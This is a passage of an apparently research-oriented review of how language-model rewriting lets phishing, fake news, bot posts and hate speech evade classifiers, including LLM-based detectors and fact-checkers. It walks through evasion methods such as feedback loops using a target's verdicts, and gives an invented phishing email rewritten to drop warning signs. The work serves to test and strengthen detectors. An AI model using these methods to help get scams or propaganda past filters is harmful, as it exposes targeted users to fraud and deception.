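| BERT-ATTACK | 35% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.231 | 0.25 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, multiplies the share of changed verdicts by the mean semantic similarity. It ranks the direct rewrites first instead of last. But they had the lowest semantic similarity, so their low BODEGA score probably reflects, in part, a real loss of meaning. In fact-checking and partisan news, the direct rewrites changed so many more verdicts that they still had the best BODEGA score.

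A very low score can also correctly reflect a poor rewrite. In the original BODEGA tests, an older paraphrasing model called SCPN changed 82 percent of the verdicts on news articles but scored 0.00, because its rewrites had a semantic similarity to the originals of only 0.09 and a character similarity of 0.02. A character similarity that low is consistent with replacing a whole article with about one sentence.

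High scores aren't fully reliable either. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion read the 20 highest-scoring examples from each of their four tasks, all from BERT-ATTACK. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might not apply. Eight of those were rumours and five were fact-checking examples, where the attack often changed a name or a number. (In fact-checking, BODEGA also lets the attacker edit the evidence for or against the claim, which is another way for the correct label to change.)

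For the later study, two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful examples, each with one from the language-model attack and one from the best competing method, which nearly always swapped single words. When they had a preference, they judged that the language model preserved the meaning better in 64 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the task. They preferred it even for propaganda, where BERT-ATTACK scored slightly higher on similarity when attacking BERT. In one example, BERT-ATTACK replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward", which hardly affected character similarity but meant the sentence no longer made sense.

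The scoring method can also change a jailbreak's measured success rate, but this doesn't necessarily change the order of the models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an attack that had the highest success rate of eight attacks under one procedure, at 52.7 percent, but only 6.7 percent under another. The most vulnerable of the three models was the same under every procedure.

### Four ways to count a loss

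A bot is still a bot after its text is rewritten, so its label stays correct and researchers only have to decide how to calculate robustness from the counts. They calculate the accuracy drop and the TPR drop by subtracting the score after the attack from the score before it. Both drops depend on how good the classifier was at the start. A classifier that catches 5 percent of bots before the attack can lose at most 5 points of TPR, however poorly it handles the attack. Statisticians call this a floor effect.

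The evasion rate avoids part of this problem because it considers only the harmful items that the classifier caught before rewriting, and gives the share of them that pass afterwards. To calculate it, researchers need the verdicts on each item before and after. Published totals give only the net loss:

net loss = 1 − (TPR after) / (TPR before).

The evasion rate and the net loss differ when rewriting exposes harmful posts that the classifier had missed. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 harmful posts before rewriting and 60 afterwards, including 10 it had missed before. Then 30 of the original 80 escaped, so the evasion rate is 37.5 percent, while the net loss is 20 of 80, or 25 percent. The evasion rate is never lower than the net loss.

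None of these measures separates a classifier's ability to tell bots from humans from its willingness to say "bot". A classifier that flags everyone has a TPR of 1 before and after any rewriting, and would look perfectly robust on TPR alone. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime") combines the TPR with the FPR:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR).

The measure d′ is based on the idea that the classifier gives each account a hidden suspicion score and flags those above a cut-off. If the scores of bots and humans form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the classifier does no better than chance. Moving the cut-off changes the TPR and FPR together but leaves d′ the same.

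The disadvantage of d′ is that it depends on a handful of items when a detector catches almost everything, because z is very steep near 0 and 1. A fall in TPR from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers d′ by 0.27, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 lowers it by 0.03. The assumption of equal bell curves may also be wrong, and one pair of rates per model isn't enough to test it.

### The 2026 bot results recalculated

Orenstein and Birman define a successful attack for each account but publish only totals. The table below averages their zero-shot results over the three rewriting models. The baseline for the two columns on the right is the clean test they repeated about six months later.

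| | Llama, original test | Gemma, original test | Llama, retest | Gemma, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean TPR | 0.993 | 0.865 | 0.840 | 0.649 |
| Clean FPR | 0.177 | 0.080 | 0.142 | 0.060 |
| TPR after rewriting | 0.770 | 0.340 | 0.770 | 0.340 |
| FPR in the rewriting runs | 0.150 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.064 |
| Accuracy drop, in points | 9.8 | 25.5 | 3.9 | 15.7 |
| TPR drop, in points | 22.3 | 52.5 | 7.0 | 30.9 |
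| Net loss | 22% | 61% | 8% | 48% |
| d′ before | 3.38 | 2.51 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| d′ after | 1.78 | 1.11 | 1.78 | 1.11 |
| Loss of d′ | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.29 | 0.83 |

With the original baseline, Gemma's drops in accuracy and TPR and its net loss are far larger than Llama's, but Llama loses more d′. The d′ result could therefore support the claim that the better detector is easier to evade, while any of the other measures could support the opposite claim.

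The missing account-level results don't affect the comparison of evasion rates, the share of bots each model had caught that got past it after rewriting. Llama originally missed only seven bots, so rewriting can have exposed at most seven new ones, and its average evasion rate must be between 22 and 23 percent. Gemma missed 135, so its average rate could be anywhere from 61 to 76 percent, but even the lowest value is more than twice Llama's rate.

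Part of the gap comes from Llama's lower threshold for flagging accounts. If the bell-curve assumption holds, Gemma's true-positive rate would have fallen from about 0.94 to 0.53 at Llama's false-positive rates. Its net loss would then have been 44 percent instead of 61, still twice Llama's.

The d′ result that favours Gemma is weak. It depends on Llama's clean TPR of 0.993, a level at which a small change in TPR changes z a lot. Had Llama missed 13 bots in the clean test instead of seven, its loss of d′ would have been 1.38, slightly less than Gemma's. The two losses differ by 0.21, and this difference is about as large as its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a measurement) if we treat the runs as independent. Llama also loses a smaller share of its original d′, 48 percent compared with 56 percent for Gemma.

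Mistral shows the floor effect. It caught an average of 45 bots in 1,000 before rewriting and about 55 after, so its net loss is negative. Missing every bot would have lowered its accuracy by only about two points. The 91 bots it caught after Gemma's rewriting could all be accounts it had missed before, so its evasion rate in that pairing could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Its d′ is also uninformative, because it flagged no humans in two of the three zero-shot runs and z(0) is minus infinity.

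### What the retest changes

Orenstein and Birman suggest that updates to the models may explain why both detectors did worse in the retest. They use the original test as the baseline throughout the paper. With the retest as the baseline, Llama's net loss shrinks from 22 to 8 percent and Gemma's from 61 to 48 percent. Llama's loss of d′ falls to 0.29, about a third of Gemma's, so Gemma is now the more vulnerable model on every measure in the table.

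The false-positive rates give some indication of which baseline is more suitable. Over the twelve rewriting runs, Llama's rate was 0.118, 0.142, 0.150 or 0.176, and Gemma's was 0.098, 0.067, 0.064 or 0.080. The rates should have stayed the same because the human accounts were unchanged and the temperature was zero, so something other than the attack must have changed.

The two models' rates also changed in the same experiments. Whenever Llama's FPR was 0.150, Gemma's was 0.064, and whenever Llama's was 0.118, Gemma's was 0.098. Orenstein and Birman probably ran the experiments in batches that differed in model version, software or prompt. A general decline in the models can't fully explain the changes, because Gemma flagged the most humans in the batch where Llama flagged the fewest.

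The rates in all the zero-shot runs were 0.150 and 0.064, closer to the retest (0.142 and 0.060) than to the original test (0.177 and 0.080). The retest may therefore be the better baseline for zero-shot rewriting, in which case the published figures overstate its effect on both models. The match is imperfect, though, and only a clean run from the same batch would show which baseline is right.

Two pairs of runs come close to that. When Llama and Gemma rewrote tweets with feedback from a bot classifier, the detectors' FPRs were 0.176 and 0.080, almost exactly as in the original clean test. Llama's net loss was 6 to 10 percent, and its d′ fell by 1.0 to 1.2. Gemma's net loss was about 75 percent, and its d′ fell by 1.9. These runs used a different attack, and matching rates on human accounts don't prove that nothing else had changed. But where the conditions seem to have been most alike, Gemma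 was easier to evade by d′ as well as by the other measures.

### Whether Llama is the stronger detector

This matters for capability only if one model is clearly the better detector. Llama's clean accuracy was 0.908 and Gemma's was 0.8925, a difference of 31 accounts in 2,000. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n accounts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.0065 for Llama and 0.0069 for Gemma. If the two tests had used separate accounts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0095. The difference of 0.0155 is 1.6 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

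Both models classified the same accounts, so the right test uses only the accounts that one model got right and the other got wrong. Orenstein and Birman don't publish how many there were, but their totals imply between 225 and 399. The difference in accuracy is therefore between 1.6 and 2.1 standard errors, which is at best borderline evidence that Llama was more accurate.

In the retest, Llama's lead in accuracy grew to 5.5 points, or about 4.5 standard errors if one treats the tests as separate. Its lead in d′ shrank, from 3.38 against 2.51 in the original test to 2.07 against 1.94 in the retest, where the gap is little more than one standard error. The models therefore differ clearly in d′ only in the original test and in accuracy only in the retest.

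## Which cues a rewrite removes in phishing, misinformation and hate-speech detection

A text classifier infers fraud, falsehood or automation from signs that have tended to accompany them, such as spelling mistakes, urgency, emotional wording and repetition. Most of these signs are incidental, so a rewrite can remove them and leave the fraud or falsehood in place. For example, a scammer can still steal a password with a correctly spelled email.

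Here is an invented phishing message, meaning one that impersonates someone the reader trusts in order to get private information:

> URGENT!!! Dear costumer, you're library card will be BLOCK in 24 hours. Enter card number and PIN on this page now or pay fine!!!

A language model might turn it into this:

> Hi Maria, we're moving library accounts to a new catalogue this month. When you have a minute, please confirm your card number and PIN on the page below so that your loans carry over. Thanks, Riverside Library

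| Signs that went | Signs that stayed |
|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | The request for a card number and PIN |
| Capital letters and exclamation marks | The link to a page that isn't the library's |
| The deadline and the threat of a fine | The sender's address |
| The generic greeting | The false claim to come from the library |

The rewrite also added two signs of legitimacy, a first name and an ordinary reason for writing.

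A simple kind of spam filter called naive Bayes shows how much this can matter. It calculates

odds of phishing = prior odds × ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2 × …,

where each ratio compares how common a sign is in phishing with how common it is in legitimate email. Suppose that one email in ten is phishing, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Urgency appears in 40 percent of phishing and 4 percent of legitimate email, language mistakes in 50 and 10 percent, and requests for a PIN or password in 40 and 10 percent. The original library message has all three signs, so its odds are 1/9 × 10 × 5 × 4, or about 22 to 1, which is a 96 percent probability of phishing. In the rewrite, the absence of urgency and mistakes counts in the message's favour, with ratios of 0.6/0.96 and 0.5/0.9. The probability falls to 13 percent, although the message still asks for the PIN.

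A language model may be instructed to use the same signs, though it doesn't calculate odds from a table like this. One prompt in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists five: urgent language, suspicious domains, requests for sensitive information, grammatical errors and unprofessional structure. Rewriting can remove the urgent language, grammatical errors and unprofessional structure without changing what the email asks for or where its link leads.

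### Phishing and spam

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails, then tested commercial filters, conventional classifiers and prompted language models on both versions. The rewriting model got no examples or feedback, but the request did name some signs to avoid, including urgency and sums of money. It was therefore more specific than the plain request in the bot experiments. The table shows how many of 400 scam emails from one dataset each detector caught:

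| Detector | Caught before rewriting | Caught after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter | 396 | 351 |
| SpamAssassin | 396 | 357 |
| Proofpoint | 399 | 373 |
| Naive Bayes | 388 | 349 |
| Support vector machine | 390 | 343 |
| Logistic regression | 393 | 335 |
| GPT-4o | 399 | 372 |
| GPT-3.5 | 384 | 354 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 390 | 366 |
| Llama 3 | 396 | 381 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 386 | 324 |

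(The published tables seem to have two labels swapped. The count that they call true negatives is the one that changes when only the phishing emails change, and together with the missed phishing emails it adds up to 400. The table here treats it as the number of phishing emails caught.)

Every detector caught fewer emails after the rewrite, but most still caught more than 85 percent. The five language models caught 32 fewer on average, and the other six detectors caught 42 fewer. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) concludes from the older filters' results that robust detection will increasingly need newer methods, such as fine-tuned language models and prompted ones like GPT-4o. The full results support this only weakly. Gemini had the largest drop, at 62 emails, while Proofpoint dropped by 26, about as many as GPT-4o. Llama 3 had the smallest drop, and it wrongly flagged only eight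 of 400 legitimate emails, so it wasn't simply flagging everything.

Llama's explanations offer some insight into why rewriting worked. It had flagged an email about a nearly full mailbox, citing urgency, panic and a suspicious link. It labelled the rewritten version legitimate, with the explanation that the email offered a convenient link "without creating a sense of urgency". The explanation for another rewritten email mentioned that the sender's address didn't look official, a sign the attacker couldn't remove, but Llama still labelled the email "legitimate". Both emails came from a version of the attack that also used examples, and a model's explanation may not describe what determined its answer.

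Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared three ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing emails. One mainly swapped words for synonyms, one followed fixed rules, and one, taken from Afane and colleagues, had a language model rewrite the emails freely. They scored ten detectors, mostly trained classifiers and rule-based filters, with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

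SecureNet, the best academic detector, scored 0.74 on the synonym version and 0.46 on the free rewrites. ScamLLM, another trained classifier, fell from 0.57 to 0.01. Swapping individual words leaves a threat or a deadline in place, while free rewriting can remove it. SpamAssassin, however, scored higher on the free rewrites (0.42) than on the synonym version (0.23).

Chen and colleagues then compared the free rewrites missed by SecureNet and Phishing V3, the best industrial detector, with those they caught. Explicit urgency was about 15 percentage points less common in the missed emails. Mentions of logins or accounts were 36 to 38 points less common, and requests to submit information were 32 to 39 points less common. Direct instructions to visit a page were about equally common in both groups.

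The missing requests are harder to interpret than the missing urgency, because getting login details is often the whole purpose of the email. Chen and colleagues say the rewrites kept their purpose, which would mean the requests only became less explicit. But if some rewrites lost the request, the detectors correctly passed them. The results are also correlational, since nobody added the urgency back to see whether the detectors would then catch the same emails.

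A conversational tone seems to matter less than specific signs such as urgency. Chen and colleagues studied phishing emails that five language models had written from scratch and SecureNet had caught. Urgency was 23 to 41 points less common in the emails that Phishing V3 missed than in those it caught, but the missed emails were no more conversational.

In a small study, Liu and Stirewalt report that rewriting lowered phishing detection from 99.7 to 88.0 percent, a loss similar in size to the one Afane and colleagues found. Their classifier was DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned language model. Their Washington State University poster, *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, doesn't give the number of emails rewritten.

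*LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that larger language models were more than 95 percent accurate, and attributes this partly to their ability to infer what the sender wants. But in one explanation printed in the paper, a model cites the threat of suspension within 24 hours as evidence of malicious intent. Ordinary phishing emails combine bad intent with urgent wording, so high accuracy on unaltered emails doesn't show which of the two a model relies on.

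No published test appears to compare how often a language model from 2025 or 2026 detects phishing before and after it is rewritten. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write some of their phishing, but not to detect it.

### Fake news in the style of a reputable outlet

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had a language model rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. They tested 13 detectors on political news (PolitiFact), celebrity news (GossipCop) and a third dataset, LUN, where "fake" covers satire, hoaxes and propaganda. These are the F1 scores, in percent, before and after rewriting for RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned, and for two prompted models:

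| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B, prompted | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

The prompted models scored lower before the rewrite, and they also lost far more on PolitiFact and GossipCop. They relied on style even though they had no training on the datasets' labels. RoBERTa lost most on LUN, perhaps because satire and hoaxes have a distinctive style that a fine-tuned model can learn.

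Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, ran the attack on three prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same three datasets and four combinations of reputable outlet and tabloid. On LUN, the most damaging combination lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 0.869 to 0.371, Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.887 to 0.407 and Mistral-7B's from 0.773 to 0.403.

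Scores below 0.5 are worse than random guessing and suggest that the models were relying on a cue that had become misleading, because the fake articles now read like CNN and the real ones like a tabloid. If the rewrites had only removed a useful cue, the models should have scored no lower than 0.5. The models also stayed about 95 percent confident, so their confidence did not help identify these mistakes.

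These results don't directly measure evasion, because they combine two kinds of error. A propagandist would rewrite only the fake articles, whereas both experiments also made real news look disreputable. LUN has equal numbers of real and fake articles, so an accuracy of 0.371 after rewriting means that Llama caught at most 74 percent of the fake ones. Its accuracy of 0.869 before rewriting means only that it had caught at least about 74 percent. In principle, nearly all the additional errors could be real articles that Llama flagged for sounding like a tabloid. That extreme is unlikely, but Singh and colleagues leave the separate error rates to future work.

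### Changing only the tone

Singh and colleagues also tested the models on sensational, emotional, objective and neutral versions of each article. The sensational and emotional versions lowered accuracy to between 58 and 83 percent of its original value. The objective and neutral versions had little effect on how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy, and they raised accuracy slightly on GossipCop. Singh and colleagues caution that the sensational rewrites all came from GPT-3.5 and may have been unusually alike. Such text might also make the models worse at any task, even one where style doesn't matter.

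Sober rewriting, which is what a propagandist would use, may work better than the small effect of the neutral versions suggests, because the real articles were rewritten in the same way as the fake ones. If a neutral tone led a model to pass ten more fake articles in every hundred, and also ten more real ones, its accuracy would stay the same even though more fakes got through.

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) found that detectors tended to judge neutral articles real and emotional ones fake. They had a language model rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone while keeping the facts the same, which they checked by hand. They tested fine-tuned detectors as well as prompted versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A neutral tone would therefore usually help a fake article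 pass as real, although in one of their examples a fake article passed after a positive rewrite.

There seem to be no comparable tests of language-model classifiers that change only grammar or only length. In the phishing experiments, a rewrite could correct the grammar, shorten the email and remove the urgency at once, so the experiments can't show how much each change contributed.

The preference for sober writing may not hold for newer models. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 genuine entertainment articles as hard news, the sober style of political and crime reporting. If that style made articles more credible, models should have flagged fewer as fake, but GPT-5.2 flagged 11 before rewriting and 16 afterwards. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged five both times, although three articles lost the flag and three others gained it. Claude Opus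 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged few articles in either version.

Fifty articles aren't enough to show that rewriting made GPT-5.2 more likely to flag articles. Seven of its correct verdicts became wrong and two wrong ones became right, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time. Verdicts also change without any rewriting. When Lai ran DeepSeek again on 249 articles it had wrongly flagged, its verdict changed on 94 of them, even with the temperature at zero.

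The models' explanations suggest that their classifications depended partly on the subject. Lai examined 85 wrongly flagged articles. In 29 cases the model's stated reason was that claims about someone's private life were impossible to verify, in 21 it was that entertainment journalism in general is untrustworthy, and in six it was both. A rewrite that keeps the story can't remove those cues.

Lai's rewriting test measured false alarms on real news, not evasion. No published test appears to measure how many rewritten fake articles get past a 2025 or 2026 model. Low detection rates before rewriting could also be a problem for such a test. DeepSeek caught only 51 percent of 347 fake entertainment articles in their original form.

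### Judging style and checking claims

The news detectors described so far mostly judge an article from its text alone. A language model can compare the claims with what it learned in training, but for a recent event it can judge little besides plausibility and style. Other systems check the article against outside evidence. If a false report says that a factory closed on 3 May, the factory's records contradict it whether the report is written in the style of CNN or a tabloid.

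Rewriting can still affect such a system through the wording of a claim, although style no longer matters much. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, distinguish attacks on a claim's wording from attacks on the evidence, such as planting false documents where the system will find them. But they also describe attacks that paraphrase a claim so that the system searches for something different and retrieves different evidence.

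*FactGuard* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the influence of an article's style on the verdict without consulting outside evidence. It does this by using a language model to extract the events from the article. An invented event that sounds plausible would still be hard to recognise as false without such evidence.

Phishing detectors can do the equivalent of checking a claim by comparing the organisation an email names as its sender with its real address. PiMRef, one of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested, does this with a knowledge base. It scored 0.09 on the synonym version and 0.10 on the free rewrites, so free rewriting didn't hurt it, but both scores were close to guessing. Chen and colleagues note that their benchmark lacks some signals available in real use, and a detector that depends on those signals can't do well without them.

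### Hate speech

The most obvious cues in hate speech are slurs and the names of the groups it targets. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services rely too heavily on group names. They often flag harmless posts that name a group and have trouble detecting hateful posts that don't. Implicit wording accounted for about 20 percent of the hateful posts they missed, and positive words such as "brave" and "respect" for about 10 percent.

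Rewriting can produce both kinds of miss. A post might say that followers of a named religion are filth and should get out of town. A rewrite could say that the people who pray in the new building on Mill Street would be much happier somewhere else, and that the neighbours are being very patient. This version removes the insult and the name of the religion and adds the positive words "happier" and "patient", but local readers would still know who is being told to leave.

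Prompted language models may have the same weakness. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) used GPT-4 to score posts for hatred of Muslims, and suggests that one post would have scored lower without its coded slur. This is an inference from the scores, and testing it directly would mean removing the slur and scoring the post again.

These observations all concern posts that nobody had rewritten, so we can't use them to estimate how many would get past a classifier after a rewrite. *HateBench* (2025) treats paraphrasing by a language model as a separate attack on hate-speech detectors from changing letters or words. Sultana and colleagues measured how often rewritten hate speech passed, but their rewriting model had feedback from the target. Detection rates before and after rewriting hate speech without feedback are hard to find.

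Results for hate speech would be harder to interpret than those for phishing, because removing a slur is more likely than removing urgency to change the correct label.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Some detectors are designed to identify text written by a language model. They check for the style of machine writing itself, rather than using style as a stand-in for something else, such as fraud. A language model that rewrites a phishing email may therefore remove the signs of phishing but add signs of machine writing.

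Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked three kinds of detector in *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*. The first is a classifier trained on human and machine text. The second measures the probability a language model assigns to the text, since machine writing tends to consist of likely words. The third checks for a watermark, a statistical pattern the developer builds into a model's choice of words.

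One attack replaced some words with alternatives from a language model, and it worked on all three kinds of detector. The other searched for an instruction that would make the model write in a less detectable style, and it applied only to trained classifiers. The attacks made detection significantly worse, while human raters found that most of the altered texts were still of reasonable quality. Both attacks worked even though the model that supplied the new wording had a detector of its own, which can often still recognise ordinary paraphrases as machine-written.

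## Rewriting guided by examples, features or the classifier's answers

In zero-shot rewriting, the rewriting model gets only the harmful text and a request. Guided rewriting adds information about legitimate text or about a classifier's output. Examples of legitimate text are the easiest to get, because anyone can copy them from a public feed. Listing the features that distinguish legitimate text from harmful text takes some analysis. Scores from a substitute classifier require labelled data or a suitable model to download, and verdicts from the target classifier require repeatedly submitting text to the platform the attacker wants to deceive.

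### Examples and telling features

In few-shot rewriting, the attacker adds a few genuine posts to the request so that the model can imitate them instead of falling back on its default imitation of human writing. This makes the request slightly longer but requires no queries to a classifier. However, a few posts may not represent what the classifier labels as normal.

In feature-guided rewriting, the attacker describes how harmful and legitimate texts differ, for example in their links, repetition or mood. A person can write this description, or a language model can draft it from labelled examples of both. The attacker can reuse the description for every text, so it adds little work per text. The method works only if the classifier relies on the listed features.

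Neither kind of guidance helped reliably in Orenstein and Birman's bot experiment.

An instruction about style is the simplest form of feature guidance, since the attacker only has to know the genre. Przybyła and colleagues compared six instructions for rewriting text to evade misinformation classifiers. A less formal style worked best for propaganda, fact-checking and partisan news, and a more formal one for rumours on Twitter. In each case, the best instruction moved the text away from its usual style. The best instruction raised the BODEGA score by 7 to 25 percent over a plain request to rephrase. Some of that gain may be luck, because the comparison is between the best of six instructions and a single one.

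This seems to conflict with evidence that language models prompted to detect fake news tend to rate text with a sober tone as credible. However, Przybyła and colleagues attacked fine-tuned classifiers, which may not respond to style in the same way, and they counted any changed verdict as a success.

### Scores from a substitute classifier

A substitute classifier does the same job as the target but runs on the attacker's own computer. The attacker has a model rewrite a text, scores the result with the substitute, gives the rewrite and its score back to the model, and repeats. A score is more informative than a verdict because it shows whether a failed rewrite came closer to passing. The attacker can repeat this any number of times without the platform noticing. But the final rewrite may fail against the target if the target relies on different cues than the substitute.

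In Feng and colleagues' bot experiments, rewriting with classifier feedback lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned ChatGPT vote more than three times as much as a plain rewrite by the same model did.

Przybyła and colleagues' attack, TREPAT, uses the classifier's scores to choose individual edits. A small language model rephrases each fragment of a text, and TREPAT breaks the results into separate changes, such as replacing "rise of" with "surge in". It tries these changes on the classifier and keeps the five versions that most reduce the probability of the original label. It then adds more changes to those versions until the classifier assigns a different label.

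These scores came from the target classifier, and real platforms rarely reveal them. Przybyła and colleagues chose this setup so that a platform could test its own classifier but an outsider couldn't use the attack as it stands. An outsider would have to take the scores from a substitute classifier and hope that the rewritten text also evaded the target.

They allowed 50 queries per text, because estimates of social media posting limits range from 10 to 100 a day. The table compares the selected edits with rephrasings submitted whole, against a fine-tuned Gemma model with 7 billion parameters:

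| Task | Mean length in words | Verdicts changed, whole rephrasings | Semantic similarity, whole rephrasings | Verdicts changed, selected edits | Semantic similarity, selected edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 75% | 0.41 | 39% | 0.72 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 55% | 0.69 | 34% | 0.80 |
| Rumours | 320 | 22% | 0.71 | 18% | 0.86 |
| Partisan news | 709 | 23% | 0.92 | 13% | 0.94 |

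Przybyła and colleagues attacked four classifiers on each of the four tasks. In all 16 combinations, whole rephrasings changed the classifier's decision more often than selected edits did, but preserved the meaning less well. The scores therefore helped TREPAT find smaller changes that worked, rather than get more texts past the classifier. For propaganda, the whole rephrasings had a similarity of 0.41 to the original texts, which suggests that many had lost part of the message.

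The limit of 50 queries had a large effect on attacks on long texts. BERT-ATTACK, the method that swaps single words, starts by removing words one at a time to see which most affect the classifier's answer. On news articles, it used all its queries without changing any verdicts. The choice of rewriting model mattered much less. Among six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the smallest had the best BODEGA score on rumours and partisan news.

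### Verdicts from the target

Sultana and colleagues tested two attacks that use the target's verdicts. The more elaborate one, which they call dynamic, works as follows:

1. The target model labels a harmful text correctly.
2. A language model suggests why the text received that label.
3. A second model turns the suggested reason into an instruction for rewriting this particular text.
4. A third model writes the new version.
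5. The target classifies the new version, and a judge model scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10.
6. If the target still catches the text or the similarity is too low, the attack returns to step 2 with this information, for up to eight rounds.

The same language model is used for all these roles, with a different prompt for each. The reason in step 2 is a guess, since the attacker can't see how the target produced its answer. The static version leaves out steps 2 and 3, so the rewriting model gets the same instruction every time.

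The five datasets supplied 100 spam text messages, 300 other spam messages, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 political claims with the fact-checkers' worst rating, "pants on fire". These are the success rates, in percent:

| Dataset | GPT-4o, static | GPT-4o, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static | Llama-3-70B, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 25.3 | 51.5 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
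| Other spam | 44.1 | 47.4 | 75.4 | 61.3 |
| Hate speech | 92.0 | 96.8 | 89.7 | 98.9 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| False political claims | 63.1 | 65.5 | 100 | 100 |

They also ran PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, without feedback. It succeeded on at most 1.2 percent of the items in any dataset, even without its usual quality filters. This suggests that small or unguided edits rarely fool either model. The test didn't measure how well a single plain request to make the text look legitimate would work.

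Against GPT-4o, the dynamic version doubled the success rate on spam text messages but gained at most five points on the other datasets. For most tasks, retrying after a failure was therefore nearly as useful as diagnosing what went wrong. Diagnosis helped more against Llama on hate speech and toxic comments, but the static version did better against it on spam, perhaps partly because of the fragmentary rewrites mentioned earlier.

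Each model attacked itself, so changing the target from GPT-4o to Llama also changed the rewriting model and the similarity judge. The difference between the two models' results therefore can't be attributed to the target alone. Sultana and colleagues also ran the dynamic attack with GPT-4o against Llama. It succeeded on 53 percent of the spam text messages, 48 percent of the other spam, 93 percent of the hate speech, 53 percent of the toxic comments and 61 percent of the political claims. Except on toxic comments, these rates are close to those for GPT-4o attacking itself.

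They conclude that success depends heavily on how well the attacker's model writes. But GPT-4o had also replaced Llama as the judge, with a pass mark of 7 instead of 6. Stricter judging could explain some of the difference, especially on political claims, where Llama's attack on itself had succeeded every time.

The very high rates for hate speech may also overstate evasion. In the paper's examples, the step 3 instruction is to remove offensive language, and one rewrite replaces a sexist insult with "this person". A human moderator might allow that version too. Another rewrite changes the claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to say that he "supported" it, and the new claim would need its own fact-check.

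Rewritten spam often had placeholders instead of the original links and phone numbers. Sultana and colleagues point out that an attacker could put the links and numbers back by hand, but the classifier might then label the text as spam again.

### Ten yes-or-no answers from a fact-checker

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four fact-checking systems that search for evidence, which should make the systems harder to fool by rewording. One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim, and a second GPT-4o agent revises the first one's instructions after each failure. The attacker sees only the target's "true" or "false" answers and gets at most ten queries per claim. A rewrite counts only if it is readable and passes two embedding checks and a GPT-4o check that the central claim is unchanged.

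The test set was 500 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, about 85 percent of them false. The attack also tried to make true claims look false, so a small part of its success isn't evasion in the usual sense. The table compares the full attack, in which the second agent sees every earlier attempt, with a version that keeps the same instruction for all ten tries.

| System | Accuracy before the attack | Success with a fixed instruction | Success with revised instructions |
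|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (live web search) | 86.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL (Google search and a Qwen model) | 71.2% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact (Google search and GPT-4o-mini) | 82.4% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster (older keyword matching) | 61.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Bethany and colleagues link the differences to how each system finds evidence, how closely it connects the search to the judgement, and how accurate it is to begin with. The first explanation fits ClaimBuster well, because it searches for matching words and often finds none for a reworded claim. It then reports that it doesn't have enough information, which the study counts as an error. Much of the 97 percent may therefore consist of claims with no verdict, which a platform could send to a human reviewer.

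Accuracy explains less of the variation in the attack's success rate. Verifact was 11 points more accurate than ICL, but the attack succeeded more often against Verifact. A system that called every claim false would have been about 85 percent accurate on this dataset, close to Perplexity's score. The four systems differ in their models, search methods and design, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

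The successful rewrites were 28 to 54 percent longer than the originals and harder to read, and they used more hedging words such as "reportedly" and "might". Hedging can make a false claim true, as in the earlier vaccine example. The automatic checks should exclude such cases, but the human raters who helped set the thresholds did not see the successful rewrites, only 200 other pairs.

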